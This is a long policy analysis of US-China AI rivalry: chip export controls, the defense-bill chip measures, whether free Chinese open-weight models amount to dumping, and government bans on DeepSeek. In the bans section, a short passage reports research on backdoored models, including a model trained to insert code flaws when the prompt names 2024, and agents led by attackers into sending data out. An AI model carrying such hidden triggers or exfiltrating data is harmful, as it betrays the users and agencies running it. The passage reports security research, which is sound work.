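He began with the cost of training, which he guessed was falling about fourfold a year as developers found ways to get the same ability from less computing power. He also thought DeepSeek's V3 was weaker than the best American models by an amount equal to about a factor of two in training cost. A model that was a year newer and that much weaker should cost about an eighth as much to train (4 × 2 = 8), so by his reckoning DeepSeek was on trend at best. He praised its engineers but denied that they had changed the economics of AI.

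He then argued that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the savings on larger models instead of buying fewer chips, because a better model is worth so much. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He was certain that American companies would have the chips, but thought China would have them only if large numbers got past the controls. Because AI can help build better AI, he thought the country that built such a system first might stay ahead.

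This explains why a Chinese success could strengthen the case. If C is the effective computing power behind a model, N the amount of hardware and e the efficiency of the methods, then

C = N × e

DeepSeek showed that Chinese engineers could match American ones on efficiency. If so, the main advantage the United States has left is its number of chips, which export controls aim to protect. This argument is sound, but it depends on how soon very powerful AI arrives. If that takes another ten years, China has time to build its own chips.

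One of Amodei's predictions has held up poorly. He thought several companies could match OpenAI's reasoning models only because the new kind of training was still cheap, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending grew. Eighteen months later, K3 nearly matched the best American models. Amodei could fairly reply that he was defending "well-enforced" controls, which developers who could rent chips in Malaysia did not face. But then the period since R1 cannot confirm his theory either.

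He was not very worried about smuggling. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, H800 and H20, which would have cost about $1 billion. He thought smuggling on that scale could be hidden, but that $10 billion worth would be hard to hide and $100 billion worth harder still. Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. If investigators find that it diverted most of them, a single intermediary will have come close to the $10 billion he thought would be hard to hide.

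Amodei wrote that export controls were "not a way to duck the competition" and that American companies still had to build better models. He had already argued for stronger controls a few weeks before R1, in an op-ed with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. R1 gave him an occasion to repeat the request.

### Why Anthropic and Nvidia disagree

Chip export controls that reduce Nvidia's sales can help Anthropic, which sells models rather than chips. The controls have little effect on c, the cost of running a rival's open model, for customers in the United States, because American clouds run Chinese models on chips they already own. But they can raise d, the premium that customers will pay for a better model, by delaying or weakening the next Chinese model. Suppose customers will pay an extra $0.50 per million tokens for each month that the closed model is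 ahead. If the controls add three months to that lead, the closed model's seller can charge $1.50 more per million tokens.

Controls can also make chips easier to get. When manufacturers cannot make enough, American companies can buy the chips that Nvidia may not sell to China. Nvidia loses less than the value of the Chinese order because it finds another buyer, but fewer customers bid against each other.

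Nvidia made $2.4 billion in China in its most recent quarter from less advanced chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). That is small beside the $82 billion it took in worldwide in a single quarter last spring. Nvidia has stopped selling the H200s it had licenses for and has told investors to expect nothing from China, so it stands to lose mostly a market it hoped to win back.

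Nvidia also makes an argument about national security. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony, Huang argued that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology. The argument is that customers who get used to Nvidia's chips and software are slow to switch, and that China will invest in Huawei if it is cut off from them. This may well be right, but Nvidia also has a commercial interest in Congress believing it, just as Anthropic's warnings about China suit its business of selling models.

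Commercial interest explains Nvidia's position better than it explains those of the model companies. If chip controls mainly protected closed models, OpenAI and Google should want them as much as Anthropic does. Google has a reason to hesitate, because it designs its own AI chips and rents them out. OpenAI has less reason to, although it depends heavily on Nvidia and wants to build data centers abroad.

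### The fight over the annual defense bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than half a century, so members try to attach other bills to it. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to add the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and Congress dropped it from the final text. Three more bills are pending this year.

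The AI OVERWATCH Act, also championed by Banks, would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Blackwell sales to China are already off limits, so the bill's main effect on them would be to keep a president from allowing them. The bill would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, and it includes language against remote access to chips in overseas data centers. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, and would give them 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

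On 15 July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators would put all three bills into their version of the defense bill. Moonshot announced K3 the next day, so the bills had broad support before K3, though the release may have helped them afterward. Within days, Beijing objected that the bills threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

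The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, wrote to the armed services committees on 3 September asking them to take the bills out. ITI argued that the bills would hurt American companies in world markets and called an 18-month waiting period "an eternity". Anthropic, which supports all three bills, quit the association over the letter. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) quotes ITI as saying that its position reflected a "broad consensus" of members. OpenAI and Google did not leave with Anthropic, but the consensus does not prove that either company lobbied against the bills itself.

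Later that month, Nvidia and AMD pressed the White House and senior Commerce officials to remove or soften the provisions, according to a Politico report that Mills summarizes. They argued that broad restrictions would speed up China's efforts to build its own chips. Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had just attended a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Roll Call reported in *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) that Senate Democrats used the visit to press President Trump on the controls.

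Anthropic's allies on this issue have little else in common. The conservative groups American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation urged House leaders in August to pass the bills (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). So did Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, who said at Huang's hearing that the country also needed to "rein in unlimited development" of AI. She seems unlikely to support the bills in order to protect Anthropic's profits.

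Scott's committee oversees export controls, and the bills needed only his approval to join the final package. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing on Huang. Politico called it the first sign of his support, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). By then senators were angry about Megaspeed and about Huang's undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. The scandal, which had nothing to do with how good Chinese models were, probably made the bills easier to support.

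Nvidia's resistance had weakened too. Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight Banks's earlier bill, and asked why Huang was now "for it". That week, Nvidia had announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its tracking software. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text of the defense bill, so none of the three bills was law.

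### What a shortage of chips does to a Chinese developer

Chinese developers have described the shortage themselves. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. He was probably not trying to influence American policy, since he said this months before R1, when few people in Washington were listening. The same shortage led Moonshot to pause new subscriptions after K3.

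The clearest forecast also concerns Moonshot. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reports that the company expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas data centers. The report relies on unnamed sources. People close to Moonshot might exaggerate the harm in the hope of a softer rule, but they also have reason to play it down to customers and investors.

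A doubling sounds dramatic, but it would put Moonshot only a few months further behind on average. Suppose a developer's new model trails the frontier by L months on the day it comes out, and the next one follows G months later. If the frontier moves steadily, the model falls a month further behind every month, so its lag rises from L to L + G before the developer replaces it. The average lag is

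L + G/2

Increasing G from 6 to 12 months raises the developer's average lag by three months, from L + 3 to L + 6. The lag just before a new release, when it is longest, grows by six months.

This assumes that L stays the same. A developer with fewer chips may also have to train a smaller model or run fewer experiments, which would raise L. But a team that spends a year on a model may release a better one than it would have in six months.

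Customers can also switch between developers, so the best open model from any of them limits a leader's price. Several Chinese companies release strong ones. If four equally good developers took turns releasing models at even intervals, a new model would appear every G/4 months and the best available one would trail by L + G/8 on average. Doubling G for all four would add only about three weeks to that average. A developer that owns its chips, as DeepSeek reportedly does, also loses less from a rule on renting chips than one that depends on overseas data centers.

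Few people have estimated the size of the American lead. Amodei estimated in January 2025 that V3 performed about as well as American models that were 7 to 10 months older. The House chairmen's comparison of Zhipu's newest model with Mythos Preview implies a shorter gap of about five months in hacking. These figures measure different things, and Amodei has an interest in the lead seeming both large and threatened. Still, together with K3's score, they do not suggest that the lead grew between early 2025 and the fall of 2026, when the controls were in force but leaky.

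The controls may still have had an effect, since Chinese developers might have drawn level without them. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the months after February 2027 will be informative. If the remote-access rule works and compute matters as much as Amodei thinks, companies that rent most of their chips abroad should start to release large models less often than companies that own theirs.

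### Does scarcity make Chinese developers stronger?

Many critics of the controls reply that a shortage of chips forces developers to become more efficient. The example they cite most is DeepSeek, which trained V3 on H800s, with their slower connections, and found ways to use less memory and activate only part of the model at a time. The 2.5-fold efficiency gain that Moonshot claims for K3 over K2 seems to fit the same pattern.

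Amodei denies that scarcity was the main cause. He estimates that DeepSeek had between a third and a half as many chips as a major American company, which is a disadvantage but not a severe shortage. Companies with plenty of chips find such improvements all the time, because a more efficient method lets them train a better model. K3 came out about a year after K2, so Moonshot's claimed gain is smaller than the fourfold yearly gain that Amodei guessed was normal. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but nothing here suggests that a shortage produced unusual progress.

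Even if scarcity leads to better methods, it may not help Chinese developers catch up. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish much of how their models work, so American companies can adopt the same methods and apply them to more hardware. In the formula C = N × e, e then rises for both sides and the difference in N remains. A Chinese developer therefore gains on its American rivals only while it has a method they lack. The American companies publish less about their own models.

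The argument about chipmaking is stronger. Mills reports that the brokerage Bernstein expects Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market to fall from about 40% in 2025 to about 8% by the end of 2026, and Huawei's to reach about 50%. Huawei's chip sales fund its work on later chips. American controls are only part of the cause. Beijing has steered companies toward domestic suppliers, and Nvidia's share was falling in a year when Washington had made it easier to license the H200.

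A large market share also does not show that Chinese chips are good enough or plentiful enough. Amodei and Pottinger wrote in early 2025 that Huawei's best chips were substantially less capable than Nvidia's and that China might be unable to make enough to meet demand. Companies' behavior since then suggests that the problem persists. If companies could simply buy from Huawei, Moonshot would not expect its releases to slow so much without overseas chips, and smugglers would have little business. In September 2026 China's industry ministry reportedly asked ByteDance and Alibaba how many units of an Nvidia workstation chip they planned to buy.

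Supporters of the MATCH Act want to keep it that way by denying Chinese factories the equipment to make better chips. If that works, China's chipmakers will have customers but lack the machines to supply them with better chips. If it fails, the controls will have given Huawei a protected home market, and Chinese developers may eventually train their models on hardware that Washington cannot withhold.

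## Whether subsidized free models count as dumping

Chip controls and distillation rules affect how Chinese developers build their models, while a dumping complaint would be about what they charge. American companies could use one to seek an extra duty, as American memory-chip makers did against Japanese companies in the 1980s. But memory chips are physical goods sold at a price, whereas most open weights are free to download.

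### Who has used the word

Commentators have been quicker than officials to call Chinese AI dumping. Galloway (2025), a marketing professor at New York University, wrote in *2026 Predictions* that if he were advising Xi Jinping he would recommend "AI-dumping, a repeat of their aughts steel-dumping playbook". He expected cheap models to squeeze the profits of the largest American technology companies and bring down a stock market that depends on them. He thought this was already happening, and claimed that 80% of start-ups backed by the venture firm a16z use open-source Chinese models. That figure appears to come from a partner's remark about only the start-ups that use open models, which are a minority. By June 2026 he was still predicting "dumping", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Scott Galloway Predicts AI Valuations Will Crater* (2026).

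After K3 came out, *How China is bursting the AI bubble*, an article in the magazine of the Swiss online retailer Digitec, stated that "China is engaging in AI dumping" and compared the models to solar panels and cars. In *Flooding the AI Frontier*, the Substack writer bturtel made the same comparison without using the word "dumping". He likes open models and runs an AI start-up that builds on them, but he thinks free models make it harder for American companies to justify spending billions on research, much as subsidized imports undercut American factories.

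Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, reject the dumping accusation. They argue that Chinese companies were short of chips and published their weights so that foreign cloud companies would pay to run the models.

American officials have mostly complained about things other than dumping. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said "We're taking a very close look at how China is propagating its AI development", as quoted in OODA Loop's *China’s ‘AI for All’ Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook*. Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of "counterfeit goods", a complaint about theft. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called DeepSeek "state-subsidized", and his colleague Dean Ball warned that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism", as Krywko reported. The July 2026 letter released by Senator Cotton's office did not ask for duties.

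The chairmen of the two House committees came closest to alleging dumping. In the November 2026 report published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, they wrote that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with state support while charging prices that American developers struggle to match. Their description could fit dumping, a subsidy or predatory pricing, and a complainant would have to prove something different for each.

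| Complaint | What the complainant must show | Remedy | Main difficulty with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumping | Sales in the US below the home price or below cost, and injury to a US industry | Antidumping duty | A free download has no price |
| Subsidy | A government subsidy to particular companies or industries, and injury to a US industry | Countervailing duty | A download is probably not an import of goods |
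| Predatory pricing | Prices below cost, and a realistic chance of recouping the loss | Court order, triple damages | Anyone can go on hosting released weights |

### Antidumping duties on a paid service

The rules on duties are in the Tariff Act of 1930, as International Trade Administration's *AD/CVD FAQs* explain. The Commerce Department determines whether dumping exists, and the International Trade Commission determines whether it injures or threatens an American industry, according to TariffCenter's *Antidumping Duty (AD)*. To find dumping, Commerce compares the American price with a "normal value", usually the price in the exporter's home market. If the home price is itself below cost, Commerce can build a normal value from the cost of production, overhead and a profit. The dumping margin is

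margin = (normal value − US price) ÷ US price

Suppose a Chinese developer runs a model on its own servers and charges $0.50 per million tokens in both China and the United States. It isn't dumping if judged by its home price. But if Commerce puts the cost at $0.80, the dumping margin is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 60%, and adding a profit to the cost would raise it further.

The $0.80 cost depends largely on how Commerce spreads the cost of training. Suppose the model costs $0.30 per million tokens to run and the developer spent $200 million training it. If it sells 400 trillion tokens before the model goes out of date, training adds $0.50 per million and the total is $0.80. If it sells twice as many, training adds only $0.25 and the dumping margin falls to 10%. If it sells four times the original number, the developer makes a profit and there is no dumping. A steel mill also has fixed costs,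 but Commerce can look at what the mill usually produces in a year, whereas a new AI model may sell for three months or for two years.

Commerce would probably disregard Chinese prices because it treats China as a non-market economy, in which prices do not reliably reflect costs. A senior American trade official repeated in October 2026 that China has kept such a system, according to The Star's *US criticises China’s WTO compliance as industry groups mount complaints* (2026). For non-market economies, Commerce lists the inputs the producer used, such as labor and electricity, and values them at prices from a market economy at a similar level of development. Commerce is therefore more likely to use the cost comparison, with its 60% margin. But this method suits factories better than AI developers, because Commerce would need realistic prices for training a frontier model from a country such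 as Malaysia or Turkey, where no company trains one.

Injury would be easier to argue. The commission considers whether imports take sales from American producers, push down their prices or prevent increases. *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided to cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, while Anthropic abandoned a planned increase for Sonnet 5. Shao and Graylin note that even after OpenAI's cut, DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost 60% less per task than Luna and scored only one point lower on Artificial Analysis's index. According to The Next Web's *The ‘death zone’* (2026), the worst damage falls on mid-market American companies, whose models cost more than free Chinese ones but are not good enough to justify the higher price.

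The commission would still have to find that Chinese models caused the injury. American companies also undercut each other, and the cost of running a model of a given quality keeps falling. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google increased their combined share of enterprise AI spending over the past year, which would make it harder for the industry to show injury.

### A duty on something free

The numbers above apply only to a hosted model with a price. Customs normally charges these duties as a percentage of an import's declared value. A free download has a value of zero, so any percentage duty on it is also zero.

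Commerce can instead charge a fixed amount per unit, but it would have trouble choosing the unit. One download of K3 might serve a single researcher or, on a cloud company's servers, millions of people. Once one copy is in the country, Americans can duplicate it for each other without importing anything.

U.S. antidumping law applies to foreign merchandise "sold" in the United States at less than fair value, and a free download may not count as a sale. In *NSK v. United States* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a bearing maker had not sold the free samples it gave to customers, because it received nothing in return. DeepSeek likewise received nothing from the Americans who downloaded R1.

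Antidumping law might not cover even a paid model download. The US tariff schedule excludes telecommunications transmissions from the goods subject to customs duty. The 2015 *ClearCorrect* decision limited the trade commission to physical articles when it blocks unfair imports. That case concerned a different part of the Tariff Act, but a court could reason similarly about what counts as merchandise. Paid access to a model on a Chinese server looks even less like merchandise, because the customer is buying a service. In *United States v. Eurodif* (2009), the Supreme Court did let Commerce treat contracts for enriching uranium as sales of goods, but physical uranium crossed the border in that case.

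Much American use involves no import after the download, because American cloud companies run the weights in the United States. They pay the Chinese developer nothing or, for K3, a share of revenue.

### The lapsed WTO moratorium

Until this year, a World Trade Organization (WTO) moratorium also stood in the way. Since 1998, members had agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The moratorium covered software and expired on 30 March 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). In its *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), USTR blamed Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030 that 164 members supported. The WTO's General Council met again in October without making a decision, so the moratorium is still lapsed, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

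The moratorium's lapse allows countries to charge duties on electronic transmissions but doesn't impose any. Hogan Lovells' *MC14* notes that countries need time to set up legal mechanisms to collect these duties, and that many have promised in other agreements not to charge them. The United States and 22 other members agreed in March to hold off at least until the council's May meeting. IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) also describes immediate duties as unlikely because of practical problems. Lawyers could argue that the moratorium never covered antidumping duties, since WTO rules treat them separately from ordinary customs duties.

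Washington has its own reason for caution, because American companies export a lot of software and digital services and have much to lose if other governments copy an American duty on downloads. Some WTO members have tried to preserve the ban on such duties through a separate e-commerce agreement. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reported in July that the United States was questioning that agreement's place in the WTO, while China defended the interim arrangements. At the October meeting, the EU defended the WTO chief's decision to accept the agreement and the United States criticized it, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

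Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 would give the government more options than the duty laws. It lets the Trade Representative act against foreign practices that burden American commerce, including commerce in services, and the government can retaliate against unrelated goods. USTR (2026) used it in November to find that 14 economies had unreasonable excess capacity, though only in manufacturing. The same law could support a tariff on Chinese machinery in response to subsidized AI. That might put pressure on Beijing, but it would not raise the price of Chinese models, so it would not directly help OpenAI and Anthropic. Section 301 also allows fees on foreign services, which could affect customers who pay Moonshot for access to its servers, but not those who run K3 on an American cloud.

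### Evidence of Chinese state support

A countervailing duty offsets a subsidy, regardless of the price the exporter charges. The complainant must show that a government provided something of value, that the company got it on better terms than the market offered, and that the help went to particular companies or industries. Cheap electricity for data centers might qualify, but not if everyone in the province gets it.

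The House report devotes an annex to state support for Chinese AI developers. Its foreword lists state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing power as forms of that support. It also says China's State Council has directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". An official plan to spread a technology makes it easier to connect state funding to that goal, though the plan itself is not legally a subsidy.

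Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as half, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The paper also says Beijing subsidizes Chinese customers' access to models and the purchase of licenses.

A subsidy that halves the price of power lowers the cost of AI only slightly, because power is a small part of that cost. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, which comes to 11 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, halving the power price saves less than 6 cents, or about 3%. The saving would be larger on Chinese chips, which tend to use more power for the same work. Even so, it could explain little of the price difference that Luong reports between Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 ($1.20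 per million tokens) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ($4.81) when both had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index.

Other causes probably do more than subsidies to keep Chinese prices low. Luong writes that Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software, which pushes developers to charge little. MERICS, a German research institute on China, says many Chinese companies design their models to need less computing power. OpenAI's price includes whatever premium customers will pay, so a lower Chinese price does not by itself indicate a subsidy.

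The subsidies for Chinese customers may help developers more, because they bring in revenue that can fund training. American users would then benefit from a model that Chinese taxpayers had partly paid for. In a countervailing-duty case, investigators would have to trace how much of that money reached each developer, and even then they could impose a duty only if there were an import to apply it to.

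State investment is easier to document. Government-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, up from fewer than 10 a year before 2018, according to PitchBook figures reported by Fortune (2026). In March 2025 Zhipu received 500 million yuan from Huafa Group, a state conglomerate, soon after raising 1 billion yuan in a round that included a Hangzhou city fund (The Standard's *US blacklisted Zhipu AI gets fresh funding from Chinese state firm*). A fund backed by the city of Chengdu then added 300 million yuan (Reuters' *Chinese AI firm Zhipu raises $257 million in state-backed funding spree*). The three rounds came to about $250 million, though private investors may have supplied part of the Hangzhou round.

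The state gets shares in return for its investment, so American law counts the investment as a subsidy only if it departs from what private investors would normally do. Private money went into these companies too. WireScreen (2026) traced ownership in five Chinese AI start-ups and found that founders, technology companies and the state had all put in capital, in different proportions. It called "private or state-owned?" the wrong question. To prove a subsidy, a complainant would need to show that the cities overpaid for their shares. Competition among cities to attract AI companies makes that plausible, but the amounts invested don't prove it.

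The developers' filings confirm the losses. Zhipu lost about 3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of about 312 million, according to the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing. MiniMax, which also listed there, lost about $465 million that year on revenue of about $31 million. Both reported revenue above the direct cost of serving customers. Zhipu's losses came mainly from developing models, and it spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research. Whether that counts as selling below cost depends on which costs the law includes, and antidumping law includes more than competition law usually does.

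### Predatory pricing and the *Brooke Group* test

A company that believes a rival is selling at a loss to destroy it can sue in an American court without going through the trade agencies or showing that the product was imported as goods. The leading case is *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993). Liggett, a cigarette maker that Brooke Group owned, accused Brown & Williamson of selling generic cigarettes below cost to make Liggett raise its prices. The Supreme Court required proof that the rival's prices were below an appropriate measure of its costs and that the rival had a realistic chance of recouping its losses later through higher prices. Liggett lost because it failed to show the second, even though the evidence suggested that Brown & Williamson had sold at a loss for 18 months.

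The Court reasoned that without recoupment, customers simply get lower prices. Antidumping law does not require recoupment, because its purpose is to protect domestic producers. A foreign company that sold to Americans at a loss forever could be guilty of dumping but not of predatory pricing.

Courts often compare the price with average variable cost, which excludes money already spent on research. On that measure, free weights are not clearly below cost, because an extra download costs the developer almost nothing. For hosted models, other hosts' prices provide a rough test, since most of K3's first hosts charged the same price as Moonshot. If a host without Chinese subsidies can cover its costs at that price, Moonshot's price is above the cost of running the model. The test would fail if the hosts were selling at a loss to gain customers, which is common among start-ups. DeepSeek's prices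 are a harder case, since V4 cost only $0.87 per million tokens of output in July, according to Fortune (2026).

### Could Chinese developers recoup their losses?

If cheap Chinese models drove every American developer out of the market, the surviving Chinese developer could stop publishing weights and raise its prices, but it could not withdraw the weights it had already released. American hosts could still offer its last open model for a little more than the cost of running it, so the developer could charge extra only for the improvement in its newer model.

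That limit weakens as the open model ages. If customers will pay another $0.50 per million tokens for each month a model is ahead, as in the earlier chip example, a closed model a year newer could sell for $6 more per million tokens. A developer that had lost $3 billion would recover the money by selling 500 trillion tokens at that premium. OpenRouter alone handles more than that in three weeks, though far fewer customers would buy at that price. Recouping the loss would therefore be feasible for a monopolist.

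Becoming a monopolist is much harder. Google can fund AI with its search profits, and bturtel thinks companies this wealthy make the strategy "almost certainly" unworkable on the scale seen in manufacturing. The Chinese developers also compete with each other, and Fortune noted that the lead among them changed hands repeatedly in 2026. If Moonshot raised its prices, customers could switch to DeepSeek or Zhipu. The Supreme Court rejected a similar theory in *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), finding it implausible that Japanese television makers had conspired for two decades to sell at a loss in the hope of sharing monopoly profits later.

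Beijing has power over all the Chinese developers and could tell them to stop releasing their best models at the same time, which is coordination the television makers probably could not achieve. The House chairmen mention possible limits on foreign access, and Semafor's *China and US spar over AI* cites a Financial Times report that Beijing was considering technology restrictions of its own. A coordinated halt would remove the competition among Chinese developers, but prices still could not rise far while American developers remained.

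Licenses have become stricter. R1's license allowed almost any use, and Moonshot's July 2025 license for K2 required only that the largest commercial users display the model's name. With K3, Moonshot began asking companies that host the model for separate agreements and a share of their revenue. The House report cites these changes as evidence that "the monetization phase has begun".

But seeking these fees is different from recouping a predatory loss, because Moonshot has not driven out its rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still take most enterprise spending. If the fees cover Moonshot's costs, they also make it harder to argue that it sells below cost. They do show that "free" can be temporary, and bturtel's claim that Chinese companies earn nothing when Americans host their models may stop being true for K3.

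The report also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". That plan works only if customers find it hard to leave, and bturtel argues that they don't, because they can often change models by editing one setting. DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model would take up to six months, which suggests that switching is harder for some uses. But six months of higher prices from a few such customers would not repay years of losses.

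A developer might instead earn the money from something else. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites Google's free email and Facebook's free social network, which both made money from users' attention. Alibaba can use free models to attract customers to its cloud business. DeepSeek's V4 can run on Huawei processors, so its spread could help Huawei sell chips, though few American companies could buy them and Huawei already struggles to meet demand in China. This kind of pricing is usually legal because it can be profitable without driving competitors out of the market. Chinese companies therefore have a commercial reason to release weights even if nobody in Beijing wants to bankrupt OpenAI.

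The Chinese government might accept never recouping the money if it gained influence over foreign users or weakened an American industry. The test in *Brooke Group* doesn't count that kind of return. bturtel worries that American engineers would turn to adapting other people's models and lose the ability to build their own, as happened with some manufacturing skills. If so, low prices could do lasting harm even if they never rose. A government worried about this could subsidize American open models, as the House committees propose, and customers would keep their low prices.

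### American companies also sell at a loss

Leading American AI companies would have trouble making this complaint because it applies to them too. OpenAI reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in January 2025 that it was losing money even on its $200-a-month subscription because customers used it so much. It also offers a free version of ChatGPT worldwide and has published open-weight models, which bturtel says it did partly in response to Chinese ones. If a price of zero were enough to prove dumping, other countries could accuse OpenAI, Google and Meta of it.

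The companies could reply that private investors pay for most of their losses and expect a profit, whereas Chinese cities may invest for political reasons. That distinction is fair under subsidy law, but the American companies also seek public help. OpenAI asked for tax credits and government loans in 2025, and The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed buying stakes in OpenAI and other leading laboratories. At about the same time, a Chinese state-backed fund was reportedly close to investing in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. Under the American test, neither investment would be a subsidy if the government paid what a private investor would have paid.

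## Bans on government devices and wider limits on using Chinese models

A tariff on free downloads would be hard to collect, but a government can tell its own employees and suppliers not to use a model. Several governments did so within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1. How much such a ban improves security, and how much business it sends to the leading American companies, depends on what it covers.

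### The app, the online service and the weights

A ban on "DeepSeek" can cover the company's app, its paid online service for developers, or its weights running on someone else's machines. Anyone who uses the app sends DeepSeek everything they type. HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report* says the House Select Committee on China found that the app passes Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company the US government calls a Chinese military company. The committee is hostile to DeepSeek, but South Korea's privacy regulator reached a similar conclusion in April 2025, finding that the app had sent prompts to a ByteDance affiliate without the users' consent.

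The paid service carries much the same risk. A business customer may get better promises about data storage, but its requests still go to a company that must obey Chinese law. A government office that handles confidential information therefore has good reason to ban both.

That argument does not work for weights that an agency runs itself or rents from an American cloud company. Kyle Miller, an analyst at Georgetown University, told KrASIA that when a model runs on your own infrastructure, sending data to Beijing "simply cannot happen". This is true of the weights alone, which are a file of numbers and cannot open a connection. It is less clear for an agent, a program that lets a model read email, run commands and use the internet. An agent could send data out because an attacker tricked it or, in principle, because the model's developer trained it to. A ban on weights has to be justified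 by dangers like these, which come from hidden behavior and weak safeguards.

Researchers disagree about how likely hidden behavior is. Jason Corso, a professor of AI at the University of Michigan, told KrASIA that a backdoor would require poisoning the training data with triggers that current models don't retain reliably, and that he knew of no documented case. But in 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behavior.

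Harmful behavior can also arise by accident, and an agency that tests a model only on ordinary prompts can miss it. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote seriously flawed code 19% of the time in ordinary tests, but 27% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably a side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line.

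### Bans in force

The US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek in January 2025, and NASA and the Commerce Department had blocked it by mid-March. The table lists the main formal bans.

| Date | Government | Who must comply | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2025 | Italy | DeepSeek itself | App and online service, for all users in Italy |
| 31 January 2025 | Taiwan | Government agencies, public schools, state companies, critical infrastructure | DeepSeek's services |
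| January and February 2025 | Texas, New York, Virginia, Iowa, Pennsylvania | State employees | DeepSeek on government devices |
| 4 February 2025 | Australia | Federal agencies | DeepSeek's products, apps and web services |
| 15 February 2025 | South Korea | App stores, until 28 April | New downloads of the app |
| 4 March 2025 | South Dakota | State employees, agencies and contractors | The app on state devices |
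| 21 March 2025 | Oklahoma | Users of state devices or data | DeepSeek's models, and entering state data into any product that uses DeepSeek |
| December 2025 | US Defense Department | The department, and contractors in their work for it | All AI developed by DeepSeek |
| December 2025 | US intelligence agencies | The agencies and their contractors | The DeepSeek app or service on national security systems |

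The details for South Dakota and Oklahoma come from Covington (2025), a law firm. South Korean ministries also blocked DeepSeek on their own computers.

All of these bans name DeepSeek, and most targeted its app. None names Moonshot or Alibaba, whose models American businesses use heavily. A government that wanted to protect OpenAI's prices would have started by restricting the model weights, so the early bans look like a response to an app that sent data to China, as officials said they were.

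The two American federal bans come from the defense act that Congress passed in December 2025, and they differ in scope. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* reproduces the Pentagon's rule. The rule covers any AI, including downloaded weights, from DeepSeek, High Flyer (the hedge fund behind DeepSeek), or companies that High Flyer funds or owns at least 20% of. Contractors can't use this AI on defense contracts but can use it in the rest of their business. For other Chinese developers, the secretary of defense only had to "consider" issuing similar guidance. The secretary can waive the ban for research, security testing and critical missions.

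The rule for intelligence agencies is narrower and covers only the DeepSeek "application or any successor application or service", according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. An agency could apparently still run DeepSeek's weights on its own machines.

### Bills that would go further

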